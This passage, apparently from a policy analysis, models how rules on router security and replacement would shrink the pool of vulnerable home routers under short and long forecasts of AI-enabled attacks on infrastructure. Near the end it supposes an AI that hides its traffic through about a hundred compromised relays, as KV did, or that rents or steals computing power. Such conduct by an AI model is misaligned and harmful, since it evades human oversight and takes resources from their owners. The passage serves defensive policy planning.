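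These results are optimistic because they assume that every new router is secure and count every old router taken out of use as a gain. If the rule only lengthens support, the number of unsupported routers stays level for the rule's first three years, as in the earlier example. In that case, assuming a fixed router life, the expected reduction under the short forecast is only 4 percent.

### Is hardening too late?

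If the short forecast is right, there is a strong case that hardening incentives would come too late. Agents can already find flaws, a new law would probably not apply before about 2029, and the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on infrastructure before then. A rule covering only new sales would leave nearly all the old routers in place when they first became useful to an AI capable of such attacks.

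But the danger continues after the ability arrives. Suppose the ability arrives at the start of 2028 and the danger lasts for 20 years, with the same risk each year. The share of old routers gone because of the sales rule is zero at the start but averages 62 percent over the 20 years. If the danger lasts only five years, the average is 19 percent. The longer period seems more likely for abandoned devices, because their flaws stay open until someone unplugs the device. This argument is weaker if most of the risk falls in the first few years, before defenders have adapted.

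If a government could get half of owners to replace their old routers with secure ones during 2027, the expected reduction in the short forecast would be at least 50 percent, compared with 19 percent for the same order two years later. Starting earlier would help more than raising compliance from 50 to 80 percent. CISA can act that quickly only for federal agencies, and only internet providers could plausibly do so for households.

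The forecasts may also be wrong. Someone who gives equal weight to the short and long timelines would expect a sales rule to have removed 37 percent of old routers by the time the event arrives. That makes a law passed in 2027 a reasonable bet, even though it would probably fail if the short timelines are right. Waiting for better forecasts would use up the time the law needs to be useful if the long timelines are right.

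The hardest objection to answer is that a partial cut leaves more devices than an attacker needs. Removing 65 percent of the 1.88 million vulnerable devices in the 2025 count would leave about 660,000. Even if only one in ten of those records is correct, 66,000 would remain, more than twice as many as Raptor Train had active in August 2024. An AI hiding its traffic might need only a hundred devices, as KV did. It could also rent or steal computing power elsewhere.

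How much this objection matters depends on the attacker's goal. A flooding attack gets weaker as devices disappear, so a 65 percent cut would be valuable even if it came late, but it would do almost nothing against an AI that needs only a few hidden relays.
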